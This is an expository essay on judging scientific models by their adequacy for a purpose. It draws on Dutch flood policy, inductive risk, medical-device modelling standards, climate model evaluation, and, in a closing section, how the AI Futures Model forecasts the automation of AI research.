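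The observations in a test need the same scrutiny as the model. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, argue that people should also judge data by whether they are adequate for a purpose. In their example, a rain gauge holds 35 millimetres of water, but that amount may depend on the wind as well as the rain, so a meteorologist may have to correct the figure before using it as a measure of rainfall. Without the correction, an evaluator could mistake an error in the data for an error in the model. In a 2024 handbook chapter, also called *Model Evaluation*, Parker lists scarce observations and the opacity of complex models among the things that sometimes prevent evaluators from reaching a confident verdict.

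### The Rhine delta model

Parker's main real-world example is a computer model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues built the model, described in *Fit for purpose?* (2014), to help with a decision facing the Dutch government. The practical aim was to protect the delta from floods and secure its fresh water through the end of the century, while the climate changes by an unknown amount. The model only had to predict the effects of different policies in enough detail to screen and rank them.

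The policies were "pathways", or sequences of actions over time. For example, a government might raise the dikes now and turn to another measure once higher dikes are no longer enough. Haasnoot's doctoral thesis, *Anticipating change*, shows the most promising pathways on a diagram like a metro map, with the points where a government could switch from one to another.

The model had to be fast because pathways combine many actions. Choosing three actions out of ten, in order, gives 720 pathways, and trying each under 20 climate scenarios takes 14,400 runs. At one run a day, a single computer would need 39 years, but the programme for exploring the options lasted five years. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore built a simplified model based on the physics of the water system, and evaluated it with a series of closed questions that reflected the accuracy they needed.

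Some of their checks concerned design, such as whether the model included the relevant variables, ran fast enough, and was transparent and easy to adapt, which would help them explore options with the people affected. They also compared results from the model and its parts with observations and with more complex models. In one check, they ran the model for past years to see whether the part that distributes water correctly showed if a key set of lakes had crossed the levels at which serious damage begins. They could not run a direct test, for the same reason as with climate scenarios, so they changed the model in various ways, such as altering the dikes, and asked experts and stakeholders whether the resulting change in flood damage was plausible.

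Haasnoot and colleagues concluded that the model was fit for screening and ranking policies, and that a complex model could supply more detail afterwards. Parker points out that the team answered yes to each of its questions but did not explain why those answers together were enough to show that the model was adequate. She finds much the same problem in the general criteria that Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn proposed for climate models in 2017, which include little about how to weigh one criterion against another. She suggests that philosophical theories of evidence, such as the Bayesian account of how evidence should change probabilities, might help to address it.

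The gap matters because some checks are more relevant to the purpose than others. The lake check covered past years, but a ranking depends on how the delta would respond to new policies in a different climate. The dike check concerned a response to policy, but it compared the model with what people expected. If the experts and the modellers shared a mistaken belief, the model would still have passed.

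A model can also rank policies correctly when its damage estimates are wrong. If it overstates flood damage by 20% under every policy, the order of the policies stays the same. Errors that favour one policy over another can change the order, so a full argument for the model's adequacy would compare the likely size of such errors with the differences between the policies. Suppose that two policies differ by 5% in predicted damage, and that the model could be wrong by 10% about either of them independently. Officials could not trust the model to rank the two, but they could still use it to rule out a third policy with twice the predicted damage.

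## Objections to judging models by purpose

The makers of the Rhine delta model could not test it in its intended use, which lies decades ahead. Many models have this problem. Some critics conclude that judging models by purpose requires knowledge no one can have. Others conclude that the standard is too lenient, because a modeller whose model fails can always claim an easier purpose.

### When nobody can tell whether a model is adequate

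Climate scientists who want to predict the average temperature in 2100 to within half a degree may have no way to find out whether their model is adequate for that purpose. The philosopher Joel Katzav argued in 2014 that evaluators should therefore ask whether a climate model's results are real possibilities. A real possibility is, roughly, an outcome that we have no good reason to rule out.

Katzav restates the argument in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*. He accepts that climate models have reproduced many past changes, but he doubts that anyone can say what those successes imply. Every climate model has errors, and to judge how much they will undermine a prediction, scientists need quantitative estimates of how the climate behaves, which they get mainly from the same models.

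His example is a system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. Models from about 2010 could simulate its collapse only if scientists added about ten times the best estimates of the fresh water that had caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how this flaw would affect predictions for the present century. The models' success in reproducing the rise in global temperature didn't help in estimating the effect, because that success had little to do with these currents.

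Dethier (2023), in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, defends a more conventional reading of the models. As Katzav reports it, Dethier's objection is that false assumptions alone do not make a model unreliable, so a critic must find specific reasons for distrust in each case. Katzav replies that he never argued from false assumptions alone. He also thinks the problem is general, because natural climate fluctuations affect most of the quantities people want to predict, and no established theory gives the size of the resulting errors.

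In *Model Evaluation*, Parker answers that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one than prediction. When evaluators cannot tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, she advises them to look for a related, easier purpose that also interests someone. Sometimes they will find none, which she regards as an unfortunate fact about the evidence, not a fault in the standard.

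Parker is right that Katzav's proposal fits within her view, but identifying possibilities, the supposedly easier purpose, is harder than it sounds. If a possibility is anything we cannot rule out, then the less we know, the more things are possible. Katzav imagines a child who wonders whether the six-year-old next door hacked into the family's offline Minecraft world while the computer was switched off. Nothing the child knows about hacking rules this out, but the possibility would be a poor basis for any decision.

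Katzav therefore sets a higher standard for treating an outcome as possible. It must not be known to be false, and it must be consistent with knowledge that is at least roughly right about the circumstances and mechanisms involved. For example, scientists in the 1970s and 1980s could have speculated that carbon dioxide emissions would delay the next ice age by tens of thousands of years, but their models were too crude to support such a figure. In Katzav's view, the delay became a possibility worth taking seriously only when more detailed models of the atmosphere and oceans began to produce it.

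Knowing only that an outcome is possible may also not be enough for the user. An engineer who learns that the sea could rise by two metres can check whether a planned wall would survive it, but cannot tell from this alone whether a higher wall is worth the money.

### Retreating to an easier purpose

Parker's advice to look for an easier purpose leads to the complaint that her standard is too lax. Suppose a consultant uses a model to predict that pumping will lower a town's water table by 2 metres in ten years, give or take half a metre. It falls by 5 metres, and the consultant then says the model was only meant to show the direction of change. The model did get the direction right, but anyone who knew the pumps were running could have predicted that without it.

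If the consultant had to state the purpose before the evaluation, as Rykiel recommended, this excuse would fail. Stating the purpose first also makes it less likely that an inadequate model will be defended because of a lucky result. Suppose a model is inadequate for all of twenty purposes but has a 5% chance of passing the test for each. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A defender who may choose the purpose after seeing the results will therefore usually find one whose test the model passed. Medical researchers name the main outcome of a drug trial in advance for much the same reason.

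A model can prove inadequate once its purpose is fixed. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference abstract, describes a recent case in climate science. Several new models produced much more warming than decades of earlier research had suggested. After further tests, scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but kept using them for some other variables.

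Stating a purpose in advance does not help if the purpose is as vague as "informing policy", which almost any model can do. A modeller can also choose an undemanding purpose from the start, which is honest but useful only if the decision requires nothing more. If the town's consultant claims only to predict the direction of change, the town should stop using the model to decide how deep to drill its wells. Weakening the claim becomes harmful when users keep relying on the model as they did before. A statement of purpose should therefore specify both the quantity the model will predict and the decision it will support.

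Even a precise purpose may be the wrong one. Oreskes and colleagues had made this complaint about the federal regulations for Yucca Mountain. The Environmental Protection Agency required the site to meet its radiation limits for 10,000 years, although the National Academy of Sciences had found that the danger might peak much later. A perfect model of the first 10,000 years would have satisfied that rule but could have left out the greatest risk. A federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year period in 2004, which supported the complaint.

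Parker intends her definitions to cover tools other than models, so an evaluator can also use them to ask whether complying with the regulation would protect people. That requires deciding what counts as protection. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, point out that "effective regulation" can be interpreted in many ways. It may require methods that are accurate enough to keep people safe, quick enough to be useful, and standardised enough for companies to predict how officials will treat their products. People with different interests may disagree about which of these matters most.

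### Whether truth matters after all

The adequacy view may still seem to depend on truth, because the claim "this model is adequate for this purpose" is itself true or false. Lusk and Elliott accept that evaluators can assess whether such a claim is true. This does little to weaken the view, because a claim about what a model can do may be true even when the model is not. For example, it is true that a metro map is adequate for planning train journeys, even though the distances on it are wrong.

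The objection is stronger when people use a model outside the conditions in which they tested it. If they cannot check its predictions, their best reason to trust it is often that it represents the main causes correctly. Parker allows for this, suggesting that a storm surge model that reliably predicts dangerous water levels may do so partly because it represents the physical processes accurately enough.

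*Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections* (Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn, 2017) examines how to judge whether a model is adequate for long-range climate projections. Scientists usually check how well a model fits observations and how well it agrees with other models. Neither check alone shows that the model will work in a warmer climate, because a model can fit the past for the wrong reasons and several models can share a mistake. The article therefore also considers whether background knowledge, such as established physics, supports the way the model works. Together, the three considerations give reasons to believe that a model is adequate but do not prove it, and further information may strengthen or weaken those reasons.

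However, knowledge of causes need not be part of the model. A simple tide table can be made by adding together regular waves fitted to past water levels in a harbour. The calculation does not model the flow of water or the pull of the Moon and Sun. Sailors can still trust next year's table because astronomers know why the pattern exists and that the motions behind it will continue. Knowing the causes also helps sailors recognise when to stop trusting the table. If engineers dredge the harbour, the tides may change and the fitted waves may no longer match them.

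Getting the causes right isn't always enough, either. A model that uses the correct laws can still mislead its users if its parameters are wrong, as in the ridge aquifer example.

Some critics would say that accuracy is what matters, and that speed and ease of use are important only until computers improve. Parker agrees that highly accurate models are desirable for many purposes. But even then people will have limited time and understanding, and a scientist today can fail because a model is too slow or complicated, just as they can because it is wrong. Parker adds that if scientists simply want an accurate description, that can be the purpose by which they judge the model.

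The objection is therefore partly right. To judge long-range predictions, evaluators need some true beliefs about what drives the system and whether those factors will persist, but they do not need a model that is true in every respect.

### How sure is sure enough

Many philosophers have held that moral and political values should play no part in assessing scientific claims. Judging models by purpose seems to bring them in, since people choose purposes for moral and political reasons as well as scientific ones. The argument from inductive risk holds more generally that values are hard to keep out, because any decision to accept a claim may be mistaken, and how much evidence we should require depends on how bad the mistake would be.

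The philosopher Richard Rudner illustrated this in 1953 with belt buckles. A factory tests a sample and must decide whether the whole batch is sound. Let p be the probability that it is sound, L the loss from using a bad batch, and G the loss from scrapping a good one. Using the batch has the lower expected loss when

(1 − p) × L < p × G

which means that p must be greater than L / (L + G).

Suppose a factory must decide whether to use a batch of buckles, and scrapping a good batch would cost $1,000. If the buckles are for trousers and using a bad batch would also cost $1,000, the factory should use the batch whenever it is more likely to be sound than not. If they are for seat belts and using a bad batch would cause harm valued at $999,000, the factory should use it only if the probability that it is sound is above 99.9%. The same test results could therefore justify using the batch for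 trousers but not for seat belts. The dollar value of the harm depends on how much weight people give to injuries, which cannot be determined by testing buckles.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that this might require a scientist to accept and reject the same statement at the same time. A doctor about to vaccinate a child against polio needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet about to vaccinate a monkey, and one scientist might advise both. Lusk and Elliott think that claims about adequacy remove the problem. The scientist can say without contradiction that the evidence is good enough for treating monkeys but not for treating children, because these are different claims.

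The purpose also shows which mistakes to worry about. Heather Douglas studied experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in animals. Researchers had to choose a level of statistical significance, and a stricter level would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real harm. Missed harm could weaken regulation and damage people's health, while false alarms could impose needless costs on industry. Lusk and Elliott observe that the stakes would differ for a company screening the by-products of a process still under development, before any industry depended on it.

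Speed complicates the choice further. California tested a quick method of assessing chemicals that made slightly more mistakes of both kinds than its standard method but was vastly faster, so officials might prefer it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 untested chemicals are harmful, and these are spread evenly through the testing queue. The standard method handles 20 chemicals a year and is right 95% of the time, while the quick one handles 200 a year and is right 90% of the time. After five years, the standard method would find 9 or 10 of the harmful chemicals and the quick method about 90. The quick method would also wrongly label about 90 safe chemicals harmful, compared with 4 or 5 for the standard method. Whether the quick method is better depends on how people weigh illness against lost products.

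Judging models by purpose does not allow scientists to believe whatever suits them. The harm a faulty seat belt could cause affects how much evidence the factory should demand that the belt is strong enough, but not how strong it is. Some defenders of value-free science, such as Gregor Betz, fear that scientists who make value judgements will take decisions away from democratic institutions. Evaluating by purpose can reduce that danger if elected officials set the goal and the tolerable rate of error, and modellers report whether the evidence shows that the model meets both.

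Lusk and Elliott expect critics to object that accepting a claim about a model's adequacy is itself risky, so the argument from inductive risk applies to it too. They suggest including the stakes in the claim, by specifying how likely success must be for a model to count as adequate. That brings one important judgement into the open, but not all of them. Douglas found that values also enter when researchers decide how to describe their evidence, and officials are unlikely to oversee every such decision.

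### Matching the evidence to the risk

Engineers have turned this reasoning into a procedure. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for assessing computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a similar approach in guidance finalized in 2023. Under both, a company first states the question it wants to answer about its device, then describes the model's context of use, the part the model will play in answering that question.

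Next, the company assesses the risk of relying on the model. This risk depends on the model's influence, or how much it contributes to the decision compared with other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision, especially for patients. The greater the risk, the stronger the evidence for the model should be.

Suppose a company makes the metal stem of an artificial hip in ten sizes and must show that none of them will crack. It might use a computer model to find the size under the greatest stress and then test that size in a laboratory, or it might submit the model's results in place of any laboratory test. A cracked stem would mean another operation for the patient in either case, but the model has far more influence on the decision in the second. The second use would therefore require more thorough checks of the software, more measurements to compare with the model's results,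 and test conditions closer to those inside the body.

If the evidence falls short, the company can gather more, improve the model, or give the model a smaller role by returning to laboratory tests. The last option settles for an easier purpose, but it is legitimate because the decision then depends less on the model.

The procedure still relies on judgement. Companies commonly grade influence and consequence in broad terms such as low, medium and high, and two reviewers may grade the same case differently. But anyone who disagrees with the result can see which grade to dispute. Neither factor measures what patients lose while a company gathers more evidence, the kind of loss that California's quick method was meant to reduce.

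### When makers and users are different people

The people who judge a model do not always know what it will be used for. One group often produces a data set or model that others use years later for a different purpose. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that this separation between producers and users can prevent adequacy for purpose from being a good tool for evaluation. She argues against Bokulich and Parker, who apply the standard to data as well as to models.

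Her example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computer analysis of genetic material from communities of microbes. Suppose a laboratory sequences DNA from the guts of 500 people to compare their most common bacteria. Very rare sequences are often copying errors, so the laboratory deletes them and publishes a table of the rest, which is adequate for that comparison. Later, a doctor searches the table for a rare but dangerous microbe, finds none, and concludes that all 500 people were free of it, although the laboratory may have deleted that microbe's sequences.

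Bokulich and Parker could reply that the doctor has a new purpose and so needs a new evaluation. Their account easily allows for this, since they expect scientists to reuse data and think that fitness depends on context. But such an evaluation is difficult in practice because the laboratory doesn't know what the doctor wants, and the doctor may not know what the laboratory deleted. Wallis proposes distinguishing three meanings of "data model".

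Laboratories can reduce the problem by recording what they removed and why, and by keeping the original sequences. A doctor with the time and skill can then reprocess the sequences, but one who has only the finished table cannot tell whether it is adequate for finding rare microbes. The laboratory may never learn that someone tried to use the table for that purpose.

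## How climate models are judged use by use

Modelling groups around the world run an agreed set of simulations with their global climate models in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) and put the results in a shared database. Other scientists use these results for different purposes. The evidence for the models is strong for explaining past warming, good within limits for projecting the world's average temperature, and often weak for advising towns on how much rain their drains should handle.

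A global climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid, with points often about 100 kilometres apart, and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Modellers represent clouds and other processes too small for the grid with approximate formulas, which they adjust.

### What caused past warming

To find out what caused past warming, scientists run the models with one type of cause at a time, such as greenhouse gases alone or changes in the Sun and volcanoes alone. Each run gives a "fingerprint", a pattern of temperature change across the globe and over time. Scientists then scale the fingerprints up or down to find the combination that best matches the observations.

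The scaling corrects for an error that would spoil a projection. Suppose greenhouse gases cause 1.5°C of warming in a model but caused only 1.2°C in the real climate. If the model's pattern is right, the best scaling factor is 0.8, which gives the correct 1.2°C even though the model is too sensitive.

Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere above it, while a brighter Sun would warm both. Measurements show that the lower atmosphere has warmed and the stratosphere has cooled, which helps scientists separate the two causes. Scientists can also check a model's radiation calculations against laboratory measurements of how gases absorb infrared light.

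In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, judged it at least 95% likely that humans had caused more than half of the warming since 1950. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, calls this a conservative conclusion. The best estimate of the human contribution was about as large as all the observed warming, so the claim would be false only if the true contribution were about half that estimate or less. The NASA scientist Gavin Schmidt calculated from the IPCC's figures that the chance of this was below 0.02%, assuming a normal distribution. Katzav objected that studies attributing warming to humans rely on simulations to estimate natural fluctuations, though he accepted that there might be good evidence for some human contribution.

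More exact claims need more caution. For its 2021 report, the IPCC compared three studies of how much greenhouse gases had warmed the planet since the late nineteenth century, one of which relied less on climate models. It chose a range wide enough to cover all three, 1.0 to 2.0°C. Each study reported a 90% chance that its own range was right, but the IPCC claimed only 66% for the wider one, to allow for errors the studies might have missed.

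Short periods are harder still to explain. When warming slowed for some years after 1998, researchers in one prominent study set temperatures in part of a model's Pacific Ocean to match observations. The model then reproduced the slowdown, and they concluded that the Pacific had caused it. Other researchers called this hasty, and later work suggested that the Pacific and outside influences such as volcanoes had both contributed, in proportions that nobody could determine precisely. Parker warns that with so many possible causes, scientists can often explain a surprise afterwards, whatever it was.

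### Half a century of temperature projections

Scientists measure an influence on global temperature by its forcing, which is how much it changes the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, in watts per square metre. If forcing grows slowly, physics suggests that temperature should rise roughly in proportion. How much it rises depends on feedbacks, such as changes in clouds, and on how much heat the deep ocean absorbs.

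*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures observed from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

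A projection can fail even if its physics is right, because the modeller must also assume how much people will emit. To separate the two kinds of error, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how strongly temperature responded to forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (ΔT / ΔF)

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.8 units of forcing, but the world warmed by 0.6°C because forcing rose by only 1.2 units. The projection was 50% too high because the modeller overestimated emissions. The implied response to a doubling of carbon dioxide is 1.85°C in both cases, so the model was right about how the climate responds to forcing.

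On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, but the improvement is smaller than it looks. On a skill score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change, the projections averaged 0.69 on both measures. The second test is also easier to pass because nobody knows the real forcing exactly.

The study's best-known projections come from a model that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988, with three scenarios for future forcing.

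| Scenario | Forcing in the scenario | Skill score for temperature | Skill score for response to forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grew 97% faster than in reality | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | Grew 27% faster than in reality | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B, which Hansen's team thought perhaps the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%. Its forcing was about 27% too high. If warming is proportional to forcing, correcting for this leaves an excess of about 21% (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error. The correction fails for Scenario C because the ocean takes years to respond fully to earlier increases in forcing. Temperatures can therefore keep rising after forcing levels off, which makes the implied warming per unit of forcing look too large.

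The correction can also show that a projection succeeded by luck. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for the response to forcing, and it failed the second test. Several models of that time had two errors that roughly cancelled. They left out the ocean's delaying effect on warming, which made them respond too strongly, and they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low.

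On the blog RealClimate (2019), the team argued that the success of both simple and complex models should increase confidence that today's models are right for "mostly the right reasons". This success is good evidence that, if forcing follows a given path, the models will predict global warming over the next few decades fairly well. Anyone who needs the temperature in a particular year must also forecast emissions, and these tests are no reason to trust that forecast.

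### The models that ran too hot

Hausfather and colleagues tested projections from models that are now obsolete, but a newer model is not necessarily better for every use. Scientists learned this from CMIP6, the generation of models prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report.

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. For decades scientists thought it was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and a major review in 2020 narrowed the range to 2.6–4.1°C. But 18% of the CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5°C, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), and 27% were more sensitive than any model of the previous generation.

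These were sophisticated models. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in the journal *Nature* by Hausfather and others, explains that the new generation treats clouds, water and ice in more detail, and that individual improvements of this kind can change a model's sensitivity. The hot models had also performed well on the usual tests, and their developers thought them at least as good as earlier ones, as Parker recounts in *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*

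In her later book, Parker traces the problem to judging models by their overall representational accuracy, which she calls the "mirror view". A good average over many variables can hide a poor result on the one that matters. Scientists therefore tested how the models' temperatures responded to greenhouse gases in particular. Many of the hot models did poorly on one such test, which used the years 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases increased considerably but other influences changed little.

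The IPCC then based its temperature projections on three studies that gave such models less weight or none, and on a simpler model adjusted to fit observations. Carbon Brief reports that this lowered the projected temperature for 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C, depending on the emissions scenario. Projected future warming was 15% to 29% less than in the plain average of the models.

For most other variables, the IPCC kept its usual practice of giving every model equal weight, which climate scientists call "model democracy". It did so because it had no reliable way to weight the models for those variables, not because the hot models had passed tests of them. Still, excluding the hot models for every variable would have discarded useful information. Projections of drought in south-western North America, for example, differ greatly between models for reasons largely unrelated to climate sensitivity.

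Scientists can often use a climate model that warms too fast without relying on its timing. If one model reaches 2°C of warming in 2040 and another in 2055, they can compare the rainfall in each model at 2°C. A planner can then learn what a world 2°C warmer might be like, but needs another source to estimate when that warming will happen. The method is imperfect because the speed of warming can also affect the result.

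The hot models drew attention because their results were surprising. A model whose errors cancel to give the expected sensitivity could attract much less scrutiny. Applying the same tests to every model reduces this risk, but Hausfather and colleagues note that modellers sometimes use the temperature record when adjusting parameters, so a model may match the record partly because it was calibrated to do so.

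### When models agree

Agreement among climate models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose that 11 models each have a 70% chance of being right about whether summers in a region will become wetter or drier. If their errors are independent, the majority has about a 92% chance of being right. If all 11 use the same cloud formula and always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 70%.

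A shared mistake can also make agreement misleading. If it reduces each model's chance of being right to 40%, and the remaining errors are independent, the majority of the 11 is right only about 25% of the time. Adding more models of this kind would make the majority even less reliable.

Climate models use the same physical theories and face similar limits on computing power, and some are minor variants of one another. Parker reports estimates that the few dozen models in CMIP may amount to only about a dozen independent ones. She argued in 2011 that agreement among models justifies high confidence only if the models are reliable on the question at hand, which is often hard to show. Corey Dethier replies that, for yes-or-no questions, scientists may assume the models are reliable unless there is specific evidence against it, because the models rest on accepted physics and have been tested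 extensively.

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier argues that the trouble lies in the hypotheses rather than the models, because agreement among models is a reliable sign only when the hypotheses exclude one another. "Summers will be wetter" and "summers will be drier" exclude each other, but "the Pacific slowed the warming" and "volcanoes slowed the warming" may both be true.

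Agreement among models is stronger evidence for a cause they share when the models are otherwise built differently. Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, argues that if such models all reproduce the observed temperatures, and independent evidence supports their various assumptions, their success can increase confidence in the shared cause, such as greenhouse warming. This strengthens the case for attributing past warming to greenhouse gases, but gives little support to a rainfall projection that depends on a doubtful formula common to all the models.

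Parker has since suggested that the pattern of agreement among models may help show how reliable they are. Models that are right only about half the time should often disagree, so if they agree on nearly every question of a certain type, they are probably either very good or very bad at answering such questions. If scientists can rule out that the models are very bad, agreement becomes strong evidence that their shared answer is right. But she finds that today's models agree most on questions scientists could already answer, such as whether most places will become warmer. On the IPCC's maps, clear agreement is much rarer for rainfall.

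### Rain over one region

Basic physics gives good reason to expect heavier downpours in many places, because air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. But where the rain falls also depends on winds, mountains, coasts and individual storms, many of them too small for a global model's grid to represent. Local rainfall also varies so much naturally that a few decades of measurements may not show whether a model has the trend right.

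Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard, in *Climate Models for Guiding Action*, draw on research that distinguishes between representing North America's Great Lakes and resolving them. A model represents the lakes if something on its map looks like them, but it resolves them only if it reliably simulates how they affect the local weather. A crude version of the lakes may be good enough for estimating the planet's climate sensitivity, but projecting rainfall in Michigan requires three-dimensional lakes that exchange heat and moisture with the surrounding air and land.

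Some researchers use the term "pseudo-detail" for features of a climate model that users could mistake for real information. For instance, some models fill the boundary between land and sea with wetlands that do not exist, because this helps the land and ocean parts of the model work together. The invented wetlands may not distort a global average, but they could mislead a user who zooms in on the coast.

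Winsberg and colleagues consider it critical to check when a model's lakes freeze if the model is used to study water supplies in Michigan, but someone estimating global climate sensitivity has little reason to do so. Models also differ widely in the rain they simulate near the lakes, and these differences matter much more for the Michigan study.

Scientists can produce finer maps by "downscaling" the results of global models. One method applies the past statistical relation between a model's output and local weather, but that relation may not hold in a warmer climate. Another runs a detailed regional model inside a global one, but the global model's errors may carry over. A map with five-kilometre squares may therefore be no more reliable than the coarse map it was made from.

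### Probabilities from imperfect models

The United Kingdom's 2009 climate projections, UKCP09, gave detailed probabilities for local climate through the rest of the century. In *The myopia of imperfect climate models*, Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013) warned that treating such figures as probabilities when making decisions could be seriously misleading, because every climate model has known systematic errors. They added in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections* (2015) that the models share many of their shortcomings. Running more models does not remove a shared error, so the spread of their results may understate the true uncertainty.

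Frigg, Smith and others also make a more general argument, based on what they call the hawkmoth effect. In the better-known butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows into a large error in the forecast. Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, describe the hawkmoth effect as a similar sensitivity to errors in the model's equations.

A simple fish pond shows how this could spoil a probability. Let x be the fish stock as a share of the most the pond could hold, and suppose that next year's stock is

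r × x × (1 − x)

The true value of r is 3.96, but the model uses 4, an error of about 1%. The stock starts at 0.3, and the forecasters know this to within 0.001. They run the model from every starting point in that range and find that after five years the stock must lie between 0.07 and 0.11. The real stock after five years is 0.31. The forecasters gave this outcome no chance because they allowed for errors in their count but not in their equation.

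Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin doubt that this threatens climate science. Their 2016 paper, *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, examines the general argument and its use against climate models. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, they describe it as an argument by analogy and identify differences that limit its force. One relevant difference is that the pond forecast follows a single path from year to year, while climate projections concern averages and other statistics over decades. Such statistics can be predictable when daily weather is not, although in some systems a small change in the equations also changes the long-run averages.

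Frigg and Smith reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that if a system is sensitive in this way, errors in a model's structure limit its ability to give useful probabilities, even in principle. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the climate is such a system and partly about who has the burden of proof.

Scientists can check global temperature projections against basic physics, past climates and half a century of forecasts, and the IPCC usually claims less certainty about them than the models' spread would suggest. Local rainfall projections have much weaker support, and for these the warning about UKCP09 is persuasive even if the hawkmoth argument fails. Winsberg himself, writing with Morrison and Harvard, says that current global models cannot provide reliable local knowledge and often give the illusion of doing so.

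## How AI timeline and takeoff models produce a forecast

AI forecasters take many of their equations from economics, where researchers use them to study how fast new ideas appear, and set many of the parameters by judgement. They have no equivalent of the physics that supports projections of global temperature. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, is one of the most detailed AI forecasting models.

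### Earlier models

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power a developer would need to train an AI comparable to the human brain, an approach known as biological anchors. She treated better software as equivalent to extra computing power. Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept a similar requirement but added a feedback loop, which assumed that AI research would speed up as AI took over more of its many tasks. *GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the same approach with a model of the wider economy. According to the AI Futures Project, Cotra's median date for AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's was 2050, Davidson's for human-level AI was 2040, and GATE's median settings give 2034. The Project's own model extrapolates from measurements of existing AIs instead of using a comparison with the brain.

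### From computing power to automated research

The AI Futures Model starts from projections of how much computing power the leading AI company will have and how many people will work on its research. The company uses some of its computing power to train new AIs, some to run experiments, and some to run the AIs that help with research.

The model multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, which determines how capable an AI is. If a company triples the computing power in its largest training run, and better methods also let it reach any given result with a third of the computing power, its effective compute grows ninefold. As effective compute grows, AIs become more capable and do more of the research that improves software, which raises effective compute again.

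The Project divides this process into three stages, although the same formulas apply throughout. The first stage, in which AI takes over coding, ends with the automated coder. This AI is defined more exactly here than by the hiring choice described earlier. If the company had it today and ran it on 5% of its computing power, it alone would get as much coding done as the company's programmers would without AI.

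Besides coding, research requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, a skill the forecasters call research taste. Once AI can do the coding, a company can write far more experiments than its computers can run, so choosing the right ones matters more. In the second stage, AI improves at this skill until a superhuman AI researcher matches the taste of the company's best scientist and people are no longer needed. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when the stage begins, and how quickly that taste improves.

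In the third stage, AIs do all the research on their successors. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, but each further improvement requires more research than the last. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before under the median parameters. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster. Growth in computing power can keep progress going in either case. In August 2026, the forecasters added a delay because a company must train a new AI before it benefits from better software, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

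### What the probabilities mean

The forecasters give most parameters a range instead of a single value. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each parameter and runs the model, producing a spread of dates. A figure such as 38% is the share of simulations with a certain outcome, and it depends on the ranges the forecasters chose. They say that only some of the parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

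| Quantity | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons of existing AIs | METR's tests, mostly on software tasks | Measured |
| Past growth in computing power and staff | Estimates by outside researchers | Partly measured |
| Future growth in both | Likely limits on chips, energy, investment and hiring | Judged |
| How much AI speeds up coding now | Staff surveys and a METR study, which disagree | Judged from conflicting data |
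| The time horizon or revenue that would go with an automated coder | No direct evidence | Judged |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | How fast AI passed through the human range on other measures | Judged by analogy |

The published forecasts also differ from the model's output. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. His main reasons were that the model might contain mistakes and that training data might run short, a possibility the model does not represent separately. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he did not trust the model very much on timelines and trusted it even less on takeoff.

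Since August 2026 the forecasts have also been explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for delays from a law, a treaty or a voluntary pause. An official can use such a forecast directly to see what will happen if governments do nothing, but to find the most likely date, the official would also need to estimate how much governments and companies will slow development.

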